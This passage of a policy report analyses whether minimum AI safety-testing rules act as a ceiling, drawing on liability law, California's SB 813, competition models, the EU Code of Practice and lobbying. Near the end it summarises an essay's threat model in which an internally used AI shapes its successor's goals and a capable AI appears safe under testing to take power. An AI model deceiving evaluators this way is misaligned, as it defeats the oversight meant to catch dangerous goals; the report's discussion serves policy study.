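The middle rows may overstate the cut. If compliance is only evidence of care, E's other forty days of testing are evidence too, so E would have some reason to keep them. Under a complete defence, those days add no legal protection. A complete defence would also attract the developers who test least, since A could gain immunity with only fifteen more days of testing. Every developer could then end up at twenty days, even if no law required them to test.

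Extra testing may even create a legal risk. In the Evenflo case, a judge writing separately thought the parents had used the federal crash test results unfairly. A developer that tests for sixty days produces more results that an opponent could later cite in court, including any warnings the developer decided not to act on. If twenty days of testing were enough to win a lawsuit, a cautious lawyer might advise against testing for longer.

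### What California's SB 813 grants

The March 2025 version of California's SB 813, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have given AI companies a compliance defence. Private bodies chosen by the state's Attorney General would have certified AI models and applications. A company sued over injury or property damage could have used its certificate as an affirmative defence, which defeats the claim, unless its misconduct was intentional.

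*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing on the bill, argues that a standard for AI could become a ceiling. According to the analysis, SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, would have created "a floor for AI governance", whereas SB 813 was "setting a ceiling", because developers would do just enough to get and keep their certificates. Once certified, they would have little economic reason to look for new risks. Companies using a certified model would have a reason to avoid examining it, so that nobody could show they had caused harm intentionally.

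This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but the analysis gives no data on how developers behave. It was also aimed at a certificate combined with near-total immunity, which is a much stronger incentive to stop at the minimum than a required number of days would be. It supports the view that a compliance defence creates a ceiling, but doesn't show that a minimum would do so without such a defence.

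At that stage, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care, which later versions also dropped. The law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), deals with auditors whom the state recognises as independent verification organisations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, whether an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The law does not require any company to have an audit, and failing to meet one of its standards does not create liability by itself.

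A developer that complies with SB 813 therefore gets evidence to show a court, but no immunity. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) points out that an audit can still help reduce a company's liability. But the clause mentions only that an audit took place, so a critical audit could presumably help the person suing. The clause also sets no length of time for testing a model. In the table above, California's law belongs near the second row, and E would lose a few days at most.

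According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an earlier version of the law would also have had the state publish a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard" for systems that substantially exceeded it. The signed law has neither, so developers lost a possible official reward for doing more than the minimum.

### The budget argument

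A minimum could also weaken a safety team inside its company, even if it offered no protection in court. Suppose the team at E asks for sixty days of testing. Before the law passed, executives who wanted an earlier release had to argue that the model was safe enough, which is the team's area of expertise. Now they can say that the company has done what the law requires and that a rival is releasing its model after twenty days. The team has to justify the other forty days, which look optional. If something goes wrong, an executive who approved twenty days can at least say that the company met its legal duty.

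The same minimum would help the safety team at A, which has been asking for more than five days and can now say that the law requires twenty. So a minimum helps safety teams argue for testing up to that amount but makes it harder for them to argue for more. This can happen even if everyone acts rationally, as long as executives care about blame and release dates at least as much as about the risk itself. Leaders who wanted sixty days of testing would not be swayed by the lower legal minimum.

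The objection that large developers are too sophisticated to be misled by a number counts against anchoring and, to a lesser extent, satisficing. But it makes the legal and budgetary mechanism more plausible, because a developer with good lawyers and accountants will notice sooner than a naive one that the last forty days of testing are no longer worth the money.

Each of these causes calls for a different remedy. A regulator worried about anchoring could publish a higher number, a range, or no number. If the problem is satisficing, testers need a stopping rule based on what they have found. If it is crowding out, they need some say in how much testing is enough. None of these remedies would sway an executive who has correctly worked out that a 21st day of testing is worth less to the company than it costs. Extra testing has to remain worth something to the company, which means keeping it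 liable for harm even after it has met the minimum.

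## The case that a minimum raises effort, even above the minimum

Competition, like liability, can make a 21st day of testing worthwhile. The arguments for a ceiling effect mostly treat each company as if it were alone in the market, but developers also watch their rivals. If a minimum makes rivals slower or their products safer, a careful developer may be able to test more, or may need to in order to stand out. Developers who can't be sure of meeting a requirement exactly also have a reason to aim above it.

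### Competition in speed

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a common worry that if one company cuts its safety testing to release sooner, the others will feel pressure to match it. They would then all invest less in safety than they would like, without any of them gaining a lead.

Suppose two equally good developers are about to finish similar models, and each can test for 20 days or 60. The market is worth $200 million. If they release on the same day, they split it evenly, but a developer that releases 40 days before its rival takes $150 million and leaves $50 million. Each developer can also expect to lose $60 million from faults its testing missed if it tests for 20 days, or $30 million if it tests for 60. The table shows the first developer's profit and then the second's, in millions of dollars.

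| | Second tests for 20 days | Second tests for 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| **First tests for 20 days** | 40, 40 | 90, 20 |
| **First tests for 60 days** | 20, 90 | 70, 70 |

Whatever the second developer does, the first earns $20 million more by testing for 20 days instead of 60. The same is true for the second, so both test for 20 days and earn $40 million each, although they would each have earned $70 million if both had tested for 60. If only one developer promised to test for 60 days, it would earn $20 million. A law requiring both to test for 60 days would make each of them $30 million better off, so they might well lobby for it.

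For a minimum to raise effort this way, the law has to cover every serious rival. The American state laws that let each developer write its own plan do little, because they give a careful developer no assurance about what a careless one will do. The law also has to be enforced. If both developers are required to test for 60 days, one that secretly stops after 20 gains $20 million, far more than any single fine under the Illinois law.

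In this example, a minimum never leads developers to test for longer than it requires. If the law required 40 days, and sales and losses changed smoothly between the figures above, both developers would test for 40 days and each would earn about $58 million. A developer that tested for 60 days while the other stopped at 40 would earn only $45 million.

A minimum can lead a developer that already exceeds it to test for longer, if that developer is willing to fall behind its rivals by only a limited amount. Suppose a careful developer wants to test for 60 days but won't release more than 30 days after its quickest rival, because by then too many customers will have signed contracts. If that rival tests for 5 days, the careful developer stops at 35. A 20-day minimum delays the rival by 15 days, so the careful developer can test for 50. The textbook baseline misses this effect because it assumes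 that how much a developer chooses to test doesn't depend on what others do.

Some experimental evidence suggests that carelessness spreads between rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people in a simulated AI race and had them choose "Safe" or "Unsafe" development in each round. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) notes that in this game Unsafe earns more in every round whatever the other player does, and its only drawback is a growing risk of losing everything later. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and when they were falling behind. However, these findings come from exploratory analysis, and the results did not support either of the hypotheses that the researchers registered in advance, about the level of risk and players' attitudes to it. Nobody in the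 experiment faced a minimum either, so it is better evidence that carelessness spreads than that a minimum would reduce it.

Companies might also restrain themselves without a law. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms choosing how fast to improve their AI, where a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once capabilities outrun safety. The firms race if the danger is low and hold back out of self-interest if it is high. In between, either outcome can last, because neither firm gains by changing course alone. A common rule looks most promising in this middle range, where it might only have to move the firms from racing to restraint. If the danger is low, it would have to keep restraining firms that still wanted to race.

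In the same model, holding back is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress for longer, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. A compulsory testing period could make holding back harder by lengthening the time between finishing an AI system and revealing it, unless developers had to disclose what they were testing.

Developers may also respond to a safety rule by putting more effort into making their models more capable. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories that divide their computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. In the starting scenario the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, an illustrative figure that Gan borrows rather than estimates. Raising every laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 percent cuts the chance to about 54 percent. But the laboratories also raise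 their capability share from 50 to 75 percent, the most the rule allows, which cancels part of the benefit. The model probably exaggerates this response, because its laboratories earn nothing from serving customers and so lose no revenue when they move computing power to capability research. Still, a minimum number of testing days would allow a similar response, because a developer can keep training its next model while it tests the current one.

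### Competition in quality

So far, this report has described testing as a delay that each developer would like to avoid. Economists who study minimum quality standards treat quality as something buyers might pay for, which gives firms a different reason to respond to one another.

In *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979), Leland considered markets where buyers can't tell good products from bad. Suppose half the products are worth $100 to a buyer and half are worth $40. Buyers will pay at most the average, $70, so sellers whose good products cost $80 to make will leave the market. A minimum standard that removes the bad products lets the good sellers return. Leland found that such standards help in some markets but not all, and that an industry setting its own standard would probably set it too high. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that a minimum may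 or may not be desirable, but found that several of Leland's other conclusions fail under different assumptions about sellers' costs.

A standard can therefore raise quality above the minimum by keeping better sellers in business. But it gives no individual seller a reason to improve beyond the minimum, since buyers still can't see the improvement.

Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, found such a reason in a market where buyers can see quality. Two firms first choose the quality of their products and then set prices. Higher quality costs more to develop, but the cost doesn't depend on how many units a firm sells. Safety testing fits this description fairly well, since a developer tests a model once no matter how many people use it. All buyers prefer better products, but some will pay more for them than others.

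If two competing firms chose the same quality, buyers would go to the cheaper one, and the firms would cut prices until they made very little money. So one firm makes a high-quality product and the other a cheaper, worse one. If a regulator then requires the low-quality firm to improve, the two products become more alike, and the high-quality firm faces stronger price competition. It raises its own quality to restore some of the difference, even though it already met the standard. It doesn't restore all of the difference, because each further improvement costs more than the last. Buyers end up with two better products at lower prices for their quality.

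In almost the opposite of a ceiling effect, Developer E would respond to A's extra testing by doing more of its own, so that it could still sell its model as the safer one.

The increase may be small, though. In a simple version of Ronnen's model, where the cost of quality rises with its square, a slight tightening of the standard makes the high-quality firm improve by only about 0.14 units for every unit the low-quality firm has to add. Napel and Oldehaver (2009), in *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, show that the high-quality firm improves by at most about 0.055 units when firms choose how much to produce and let the market set the price. If quality were proportional to days of testing, requiring ten extra days from A would then lead E to add at most about half a day.

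Adding a third firm can reverse the result. *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition* (Pezzino, 2006) compares the main models, including Scarpa's (1998), in which three firms compete on price.

| Model | Competition | Middle firm's quality | Top firm's quality | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronnen | Two firms, prices | No middle firm | Rises | Rises |
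| Valletti | Two firms, quantities | No middle firm | Rises slightly | Rises |
| Scarpa | Three firms, prices | Rises | Falls | Falls |
| Pezzino | Three firms, quantities | Falls slightly | Rises slightly | Rises |

In Scarpa's model, the middle firm improves to get away from the bottom firm, but this brings it closer to the top firm. The top firm could improve too, but price competition is now so intense that the highest quality no longer earns enough to cover its cost, so the top firm cuts back. This would be bad for AI safety, because the developer doing the most testing would do less. It would also look like a ceiling effect from the outside, even though no developer had anchored on the minimum or lost motivation.

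Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, found that even a mild standard reduces total welfare when firms compete in quantities. Both firms lose profits, and some buyers leave the market. But Valletti did not count harm to bystanders, which is the main reason to regulate dangerous AI models, so the drop in welfare is a weaker objection for AI than for a product like furniture.

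It isn't obvious which of these models best describes AI developers. There are more than two developers, and they compete on price, which points towards Scarpa's model. But Napel and Oldehaver note that quantity competition can also describe firms that choose their capacity first and then compete on price. This may fit AI companies, which have to build or rent data centres before they can serve customers. The models also let firms differ only in quality, whereas E could distinguish itself from A by making its AI better at programming without testing it any longer.

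### Can buyers see safety?

Ronnen's argument holds only if buyers can tell which model is safer and will pay extra for it. Where buyers can't judge quality before buying, competition may lower quality. *Competition and the incentive to produce high quality* (Kranton, 2003) shows that competition for customers can eliminate the higher price firms need to keep making good products.

Buyers can see some kinds of AI safety. A travel agency soon learns whether its chatbot insults customers or gives them bad legal advice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses this example and models one AI provider selling to several competing businesses. The businesses suffer when the AI misbehaves, so they will pay the provider more for safer AI.

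In Tsoy's model, a minimum has no effect on businesses that already exceed it, and those below it do just enough to comply, because each business's best investment in safety doesn't depend on what its competitors invest. However, a minimum imposed on the businesses never lowers the provider's investment in safety and can raise it. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, by contrast, weak regulation can reduce safety. Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks, so it covers the faults customers are most likely to notice.

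Customers would find it much harder to see whether a developer missed a model's ability to help build a biological weapon. Developers publish some test results, but only an expert can judge whether the testers tried hard enough. Most of the harm would also fall on people who never bought the model. Even a well-informed customer might therefore choose the cheaper model, just as drivers pay more readily for airbags than for a cleaner exhaust.

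Buyers might still learn about carelessness in other ways, such as through a leak or an accident. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a chance that people find out a developer has ignored safety and stop using its products. In the payoff table above, a developer that rushes while its rival is careful earns $90 million instead of $70 million. A 14 percent chance of being exposed and losing all its sales would be enough to remove the incentive to rush. Publicity could therefore partly substitute for a minimum, provided customers would actually leave.

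A legal minimum may change what buyers believe. In Garella and Petrakis's 2008 model, as summarised by Napel and Oldehaver, buyers have imperfect information and expect better quality once a standard exists. That could help a new, unknown AI company. But if customers conclude that every legal AI model is safe enough, E will find it harder to charge more for its extra forty days of testing.

No published study seems to measure whether AI customers pay more for models that developers have tested for longer. Without that evidence, Ronnen's argument is more convincing for reliability and everyday misbehaviour than for the catastrophic risks that most of the new AI rules address.

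### The compliance margin

Firms have a simpler reason to exceed a minimum when chance affects whether they meet it, as with China's pass rates. Suppose a law requires a model's safeguards to withstand expert attackers for at least 20 hours. Some teams are better or luckier than others, so the same safeguards might last 16 hours in one official test and 25 in another.

If the results follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, only 5 percent of them fall more than 1.645*s* below the average. A developer that accepts a 5 percent risk of failing a minimum of *F* should therefore aim for an average of

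*F* + 1.645*s*.

With *F* = 20 and *s* = 5, the developer should aim for about 28 hours, which includes a compliance margin of eight hours. The table shows how the target changes with the spread of the results and the risk the developer will accept.

| Standard deviation of results | Target at a 5 percent risk of failing | Target at a 20 percent risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours |
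| 1 hour | 21.6 hours | 20.8 hours |
| 5 hours | 28.2 hours | 24.2 hours |
| 10 hours | 36.5 hours | 28.4 hours |

How much risk of failing a developer will accept depends on the consequences. A developer that would have to delay a major release may want to be almost certain of passing, while one that faces only a small fine may leave almost no margin above the minimum. Researchers would have to measure how much margin firms leave in practice, and they have the best chance of doing so in industries with long experience of regulation.

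A margin of this size could offset much of the ceiling effect. If the five developers' figures of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60 were hours of resistance to attack instead of days of testing, their average with no rule would be 27. Under a 20-hour minimum with *s* = 5, A, B and C would all aim for about 28, and the average would rise to about 37 if D and E didn't react. If D and E cut back as far as they safely could, they would also stop at about 28. The average would then be about 28, slightly above the original 27, whereas it fell to 20 when everyone stopped exactly at the minimum.

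These arguments give little reason to expect developers to exceed a minimum number of testing days. A developer can count the days, and if the team loses two to illness or a computer failure, it can release the model two days later. Because it can be sure of reaching 20 days, the standard deviation of the number it completes is close to zero, and so is the margin it needs above the minimum. In Napel and Oldehaver's model, where firms choose their quality without uncertainty, the low-quality firm also ends up exactly at the standard. Any input requirement encourages exact compliance in the same way, because the developer controls the quantity that the regulator counts.

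Outcome requirements give developers a reason to do more than the minimum, but only if they can't discard failed results. If a developer could run the test privately and report only its best result, it would need hardly any margin. With a 50 percent chance of passing each time, it would pass at least once in five independent attempts about 97 percent of the time. A developer might also make its results more predictable instead of improving the model. Under China's 90 percent pass rate, a provider that accepts a 5 percent risk of failing needs a model that answers acceptably about 94 percent of the time if the test has 100 questions, but only about 91.5 percent if it has 1,000. Because the longer test measures the model more precisely, it gives the provider less reason to exceed the standard.

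Uncertainty about the law can lead a developer to plan a margin even when the requirement is counted in days. The EU Code's 20 business days are only an example, so a developer can't be sure how many the regulator would accept. If it thinks the answer is probably around 20 but could easily be five days more or less, the same formula gives a plan of 28 days. A law that fixed the number at exactly 20 would remove this reason for the extra eight. But the vaguer wording only affects developers who worry that 20 days might not be enough, since those that treat the published example as safe will plan for 20 under either version.

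## The case that developers redirect effort to suit the rule

The developers in the earlier examples choose only how long to test. A company that studies a rule closely can also leave safety work to another company that the rule covers, lobby for an easier requirement, begin the required testing period before its model is finished, or keep its best models for its own staff. All of these can be legal, and a count of testing days may not reveal them.

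In a well-known case, some carmakers designed engines to run cleanly only during official emissions tests. There is much less evidence about AI companies. Economic models and the wording of the rules show that developers have incentives to redirect their effort, but the best record of what they have actually done is about lobbying.

### Leaving safety to the next company

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model an AI product that a general developer creates and a specialist company adapts for a particular use, such as medical screening. The regulator first sets a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The companies then bargain over how to share the revenue. The general developer brings the product to a safety level *b0*, and the specialist raises it to *b1*. If either company drops out, both earn nothing.

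In the simplest version, customers pay only for safety, and the final product earns *r* · *b1*. If *d* is the general developer's share, the general developer (G) and the specialist (D) earn

*U_G* = *d* · *r* · *b1* − *c0* · *b0*²

*U_D* = (1 − *d*) · *r* · *b1* − *c1* · (*b1* − *b0*)²

where *c0* and *c1* determine how much safety costs each company. Because the costs are squared, each improvement costs more than the last, so two companies can reach a given level more cheaply by sharing the work.

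For example, suppose *r* is 2, both costs are 1, and the companies always split the revenue equally. Each company then earns the final level of safety minus the square of its own contribution. Without a rule, the specialist and the general developer each contribute 0.5, because at that point a little more safety would cost either company as much as it earned. The product reaches a safety level of 1.0, and each company earns 0.75.

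Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.8, below its current 1.0. The general developer can then supply nothing and rely on the specialist to meet the requirement. On its own, the specialist would have stopped at 0.5, but it can still make a small profit at 0.8, so it complies. The general developer earns 0.8 instead of 0.75, and the product's safety falls from 1.0 to 0.8.

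The table shows what happens at other levels.

| Minimum for the specialist | General developer supplies | Specialist adds | Final safety | General developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |

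A minimum below 0.75 has no effect, because the general developer earns more by carrying on as before. A minimum between 0.75 and 1.0 makes the product less safe. Above 1.0, it makes the product safer, but the general developer does only enough to stop the specialist from dropping out.

A specialist that expected its earnings to fall from 0.75 to 0.16 would probably demand a larger share of the revenue, and Laufer and colleagues allow for this. In their own example, *r* and both costs are 1, and the companies choose the split that maximises their combined earnings. A minimum of 0.49 still reduces safety, though only from 0.5 to 0.49. Their simulations suggest that the same happens under three other theories of bargaining. They also prove that, for any split that gives both companies some revenue, some minimum for the specialist lowers safety. When the general developer keeps more of the revenue,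 a wider range of minimums lowers safety, and the drop is larger.

In another simulation, the companies also invested in performance, and three specialists adapted the same AI. A safety minimum that applied only to the specialists reduced safety in two of the three fields, and total safety fell.

Setting a minimum for both companies can solve the problem. In the illustration above, suppose the general developer has to supply at least 0.6 and the final product has to reach 1.2. Each company then contributes 0.6 and earns 0.84, so both are better off and the product is safer. They couldn't rely on a promise to do the same, because once the general developer had supplied 0.6, the specialist would earn slightly more, 0.85, by adding only 0.5. The general developer would then earn 0.74, less than it earns with no agreement. Laufer and colleagues prove that in the simple version of their model,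 there is always a pair of minimums, slightly above what the companies would do anyway, that benefits both. They suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

The harmful result occurs only if the specialist can replace the safety work that the general developer drops. A medical software company can check whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice about drug doses. It is much less likely to have the staff to test whether the underlying model could help someone build a biological weapon. If the specialist can't do the missing work, the general developer has less reason to rely on it, but a law that covers only the specialist would also do little about the danger. The EU's safety chapter avoids this problem by placing its duties on the companies that develop the models.

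### Influencing the next minimum

If companies expect a regulator to base a minimum on what they already do, they have a reason to do less before the regulator decides. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Quality Leadership When Regulatory Standards Are Forthcoming*, model a market with a high-quality firm and a low-quality firm, in which the high-quality firm can commit to a level of quality before the regulator sets the minimum. It chooses a lower quality than it otherwise would, which leads the regulator to set a weaker standard, and the two firms then compete less with each other.

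The careful developer, Developer E, has this incentive. In Ronnen's model, discussed above, E improves once the law forces A to improve. If E can act before the law is written, it may prefer to test for less than sixty days so that the law requires less of A.

A similar problem can arise after a minimum exists, if the regulator keeps updating it. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, models a manager who earns a bonus *B* for each unit of output above a target. Each year, the target moves part of the way towards what the manager achieved. An extra unit therefore earns *B* now but makes later bonuses harder to get. If the target closes a fraction *k* of the gap each year and the interest rate is *i*, the extra unit is really worth

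*B* · *i* / (*i* + *k*).

If the interest rate is 10 percent and the target closes 30 percent of the gap, the manager gains only a quarter of the stated bonus by producing more, so the manager produces less.

The ratchet effect is probably weaker for a testing minimum than for a bonus. A higher minimum burdens a developer only if the developer later wants to test for less time. If E always tests for sixty days, a rise in the minimum from twenty days to forty does not affect its own testing but delays its rivals. E might even publicise its sixty days in the hope of such a rise. The developer with the strongest reason to hide its testing time is one that tests an unusually worrying model for ninety days and fears that officials will expect ninety days for every later model.

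The EU Code's requirement for "state of the art" elicitation also rises as developers improve. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* defined this as matching the best-known combination of techniques, whether the developer used them internally or someone else had documented them. A developer that published a better technique would therefore have raised the requirement for everyone. A developer that kept the technique secret would still have had to use it, but officials would have found it harder to notice if the developer stopped.

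Samwald and colleagues try to reduce the penalty for improving. Their final text encourages developers to advance the state of the art and recognises methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently, so a developer that finds a cheaper way to run a good test could benefit from telling the regulator.

There seems to be no public evidence that an AI developer has cut its testing, or hidden good practice, to keep a future minimum low. Such behavior would be hard to detect because a company that tests less could blame its budget or release schedule.

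### Lobbying over the EU Code

The drafting of the EU Code is more direct evidence of how companies respond to a proposed minimum. The drafters published the second draft in December 2024 and the third in March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

The second draft included far more numbers than the final Code, all listed as "potential" performance indicators. A developer's engineering hours on elicitation would average 75 percent of those on its largest non-safety project for the most serious risks, and 33 percent for lower risks. Larger companies would also spend 10 percent of their research hours on exploratory safety research, and at least 80 percent of the evaluations they relied on for the most serious risks would be state of the art.

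The elicitation target would have tied safety work to commercial work, so the target would have grown with the developer. But a developer could have met some of these targets without doing any more testing. Suppose the figure for its largest non-safety project is 10,000 hours, which makes the elicitation target 7,500. If the developer splits that project into two equal ones, the target falls to 3,750. Or suppose seven of its ten evaluations are state of the art. If it drops two of the other three, seven out of eight qualify, and it passes the 80 percent target with fewer tests.

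Microsoft objected to the hours target on other grounds. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, it argued that fixed percentages of engineering hours could lock in current methods and discourage companies from automating tests. It asked for requirements based more on outcomes. Germany's official lobby register identifies the author as Microsoft's German subsidiary, Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, in the entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (Lobbyregister, 2024). The subsidiary sent these comments to the German economy ministry in February 2025 and a further submission, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, in April.

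The table compares some of Microsoft's requests with the final Code.

| What a draft asked for | What Microsoft wanted | What the final Code says |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation hours as a percentage of a non-safety project | Requirements based on outcomes | No percentage; "state of the art" elicitation and "adequate" resources |
| Reports every six months on whether the company's safety framework is adequate and the company follows it | Updates when risks change substantially | An assessment at least every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason for concern |
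| External evaluation of models | An optional method | Required, with two exemptions |
| Specific qualifications for evaluation teams | No prescribed qualifications | Examples such as a relevant PhD or equivalent experience |
| Harmful manipulation as a main category of risk | A factor for developers to consider | One of four risks that developers must assess |

Microsoft got some of what it wanted, but the table doesn't show that its lobbying caused the changes. The drafters received 336 responses to their survey on the second draft, and they had their own reasons for removing the numbers. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no performance indicators and said not to expect any in the final version. The drafters wanted measures that companies could not easily circumvent, and planned to avoid unnecessary "proxy terms or metrics".

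Microsoft's point about automation is also reasonable. If a team automates its red-teaming and cuts the work from 1,000 hours to 200, it moves further from an hours target even though it runs just as many attacks, so regulators who count hours would discourage that improvement. But the Code lets each developer write its own criteria for acceptable risk, so replacing hours with outcomes gives developers more room to judge their own work.

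Neither of Microsoft's two submissions mentions a number of days, so they don't show the company trying to shorten the twenty business days. The third draft committed developers to assess risks at "appropriate points" in a model's life, particularly before release. The final Code makes release a firm deadline for the full assessment, alongside its twenty-day example. Microsoft's complaint about time concerned external evaluators. In its February submission, it objected to giving them sufficient time, engineering support and computing power, along with "non-restrictive" access to models. It argued that these expectations went far beyond the industry's "still-evolving norms", and suggested that the Code recognise assessments after release, including bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws.

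In its April submission, the company added that few outside experts can assess these risks and that standards for judging them are still at an early stage. Both claims may be true, but developers largely set the norms for outside access, and the number of evaluators depends partly on how many developers hire them. If regulators treat limited current practice as a reason to require little, developers as a group benefit from keeping it limited, much as in the model by Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell. The submissions are evidence that a company used current practice to argue for a weaker requirement, but not that it held back its testing for that purpose.

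Microsoft also wanted the Code to cover only AI models, and to leave the products built with them to other parts of the AI Act. In Laufer and colleagues' terms, this would shift some of the required work from the general developer to the specialist. The final chapter applies only to models. But Samwald and colleagues expect developers to consider the software that others may foreseeably build around a model, so developers can't leave all of that work to the specialist.

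Other companies had similar complaints. Twelve digital industry associations called the third draft "encouraging - but still insufficient" in an open letter, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. Bitkom (2025), a German digital industry association, said that the drafters had simplified the final Code but that its testing duties were still extensive and vaguely worded. Industry had therefore objected to both overly rigid numbers and overly vague wording. A regulator trying to satisfy both complaints would have to require less testing or find a precise requirement that companies considered flexible enough.

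### Choosing which model to test, and when

During training, a developer saves many versions of a model, known as checkpoints. If a rule requires twenty business days of testing but doesn't say which checkpoint to test, the developer can choose when those days begin.

Suppose a developer will finish training a model in 15 business days. If it waits for the final version and then tests it for 20 days, it can release the model on day 35. If it starts testing an earlier checkpoint today, it can finish 20 days of testing on day 20. It can report 20 days of testing either way, but in the second case it spends only five of them on the version the public will use.

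Starting tests early is often good practice, though, because it gives developers more time to fix problems and can reveal dangers before employees begin using the model. It becomes harmful when developers substitute an early test for a later one and the model has changed a great deal in between.

The EU Code lets developers decide some of the timing of their tests. The lighter tests that Samwald and colleagues require take place at "trigger points", which each developer chooses and has to justify. A trigger could be an amount of computing power used in training, a date, or the point when more people get access to the model. In the full assessment, a developer need not repeat earlier work that is "still appropriate". This avoids duplication, but the developer is again the first to judge whether an old result still applies.

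Developers can also save effort by arguing that a new model is similar to an old one. The second draft encouraged them to test a model in less depth if it was so similar to an existing one that most AI safety researchers would expect a very similar risk profile. Under the final Code's exemption from external evaluation for "similarly safe or safer" models, described earlier, the developer checks a list of conditions instead of judging what most researchers would expect.

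In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025) argues that this kind of exemption puts effort where it matters most. Campos, who founded the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, gives the example of a company that trains Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it will have little extra to do for them. Suppose it has 60 days of expert time. It could spend 50 on the most capable model and five on each of the others, instead of 20 on each, and would probably find more of the serious problems.

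A developer could use the exemption to avoid outside scrutiny by releasing five small upgrades instead of one large one and arguing each time that the gain was too minor to matter. The Code's conditions on the older model limit this, but the small gains could still add up if officials accept an upgrade that skipped external evaluation as the reference for the next. Developers report their assessments to the AI Office, so outsiders will find it hard to count how many claim the exemption or to judge their reasons.

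A company may also try to keep a model outside the rules. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This gives developers an incentive to stop just below that amount. A leading developer would probably lose too much capability by doing so, but a smaller one might not. Campos says that the Code's chairs have publicly suggested raising the threshold to 10²⁶, which would exempt more models without any change to them.

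Campos also describes what he saw as an attempt by Meta, which hadn't signed the Code, to avoid the rules. He said Meta added a notice to its model downloads telling people not to deploy the model in the EU, and he expected the AI Office to reject this as a way of complying. His description, from a talk in August 2025, is loose and doesn't show that Meta tested the model any less, but it suggests that a company may respond to a testing rule by changing where it offers a model.

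The Code's structure makes some of these tactics harder. Campos points out that its detailed measures all serve broader commitments, so a company gains little by satisfying a measure in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, a developer that tests only an early checkpoint still has to show that the released model's risks are acceptable. This protection depends on the AI Office's willingness to challenge a developer that has followed the measures but not served their purpose.

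### Keeping models inside the company

If a rule applies only when a model reaches the public, a developer can delay the testing by delaying the release. Its employees can still use the model to write code, run experiments and help build the next one.

Suppose a rule requires 20 business days of testing before a model is released, and a company trains six models a year. Releasing all six would require 120 days of testing. If the company releases two and uses the other four only internally, it needs just 40 days of testing. Each released model still gets the full 20 days, but the rule requires no testing of the other four.

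Giving up four releases would usually cost a company far more than the testing, so a twenty-day minimum alone is unlikely to make a company do so. The incentive would be stronger for a company that gained a lot from using its models in research or already planned to keep some of them private.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on the AI Futures notes blog, argues that such delays can increase the danger. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. The essay is mainly concerned with an AI that takes power for itself or for a small group. Before an AI capable of this exists, a company may use an earlier model to automate much of its research, and that model could then shape its successor's goals. By the time the company tests the successor for public release, it may be too late to correct those goals, or even to detect them, since a very capable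 AI might be able to appear safe.

The essay also argues that public release lets researchers, businesses and governments learn what AI can do and prepare for it. If the public sees only models several months old, fewer people will be able to react. The essay therefore tentatively recommends that governments and companies avoid delaying public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

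The essay's author acknowledges several objections. Delaying release probably reduces the near-term risk that criminals will use a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A delay also makes it harder for rival companies to use the model in their research or train new models on its answers. And a rule on public release might be a political step towards a rule on internal use. The author thinks the benefits of release are probably greater overall, but is "far from confident".

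The essay lists the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the rules that could widen the gap between internal and public models. It cites SB 53's requirement that large developers publish a report on their risk assessments and evaluations before they release a frontier model. A developer that has already done those assessments and evaluations may lose very little time by publishing the report. The law would delay releases more if it made developers start testing only once the model was otherwise ready to sell.

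METR shares the concern about internal use but recommends more testing instead of faster release. It wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities at least before they let their employees use a model widely. Under such a rule, a developer could no longer avoid the test by keeping the model private. The rule would also be a greater burden on the company, because its own researchers would have to wait for the new model.

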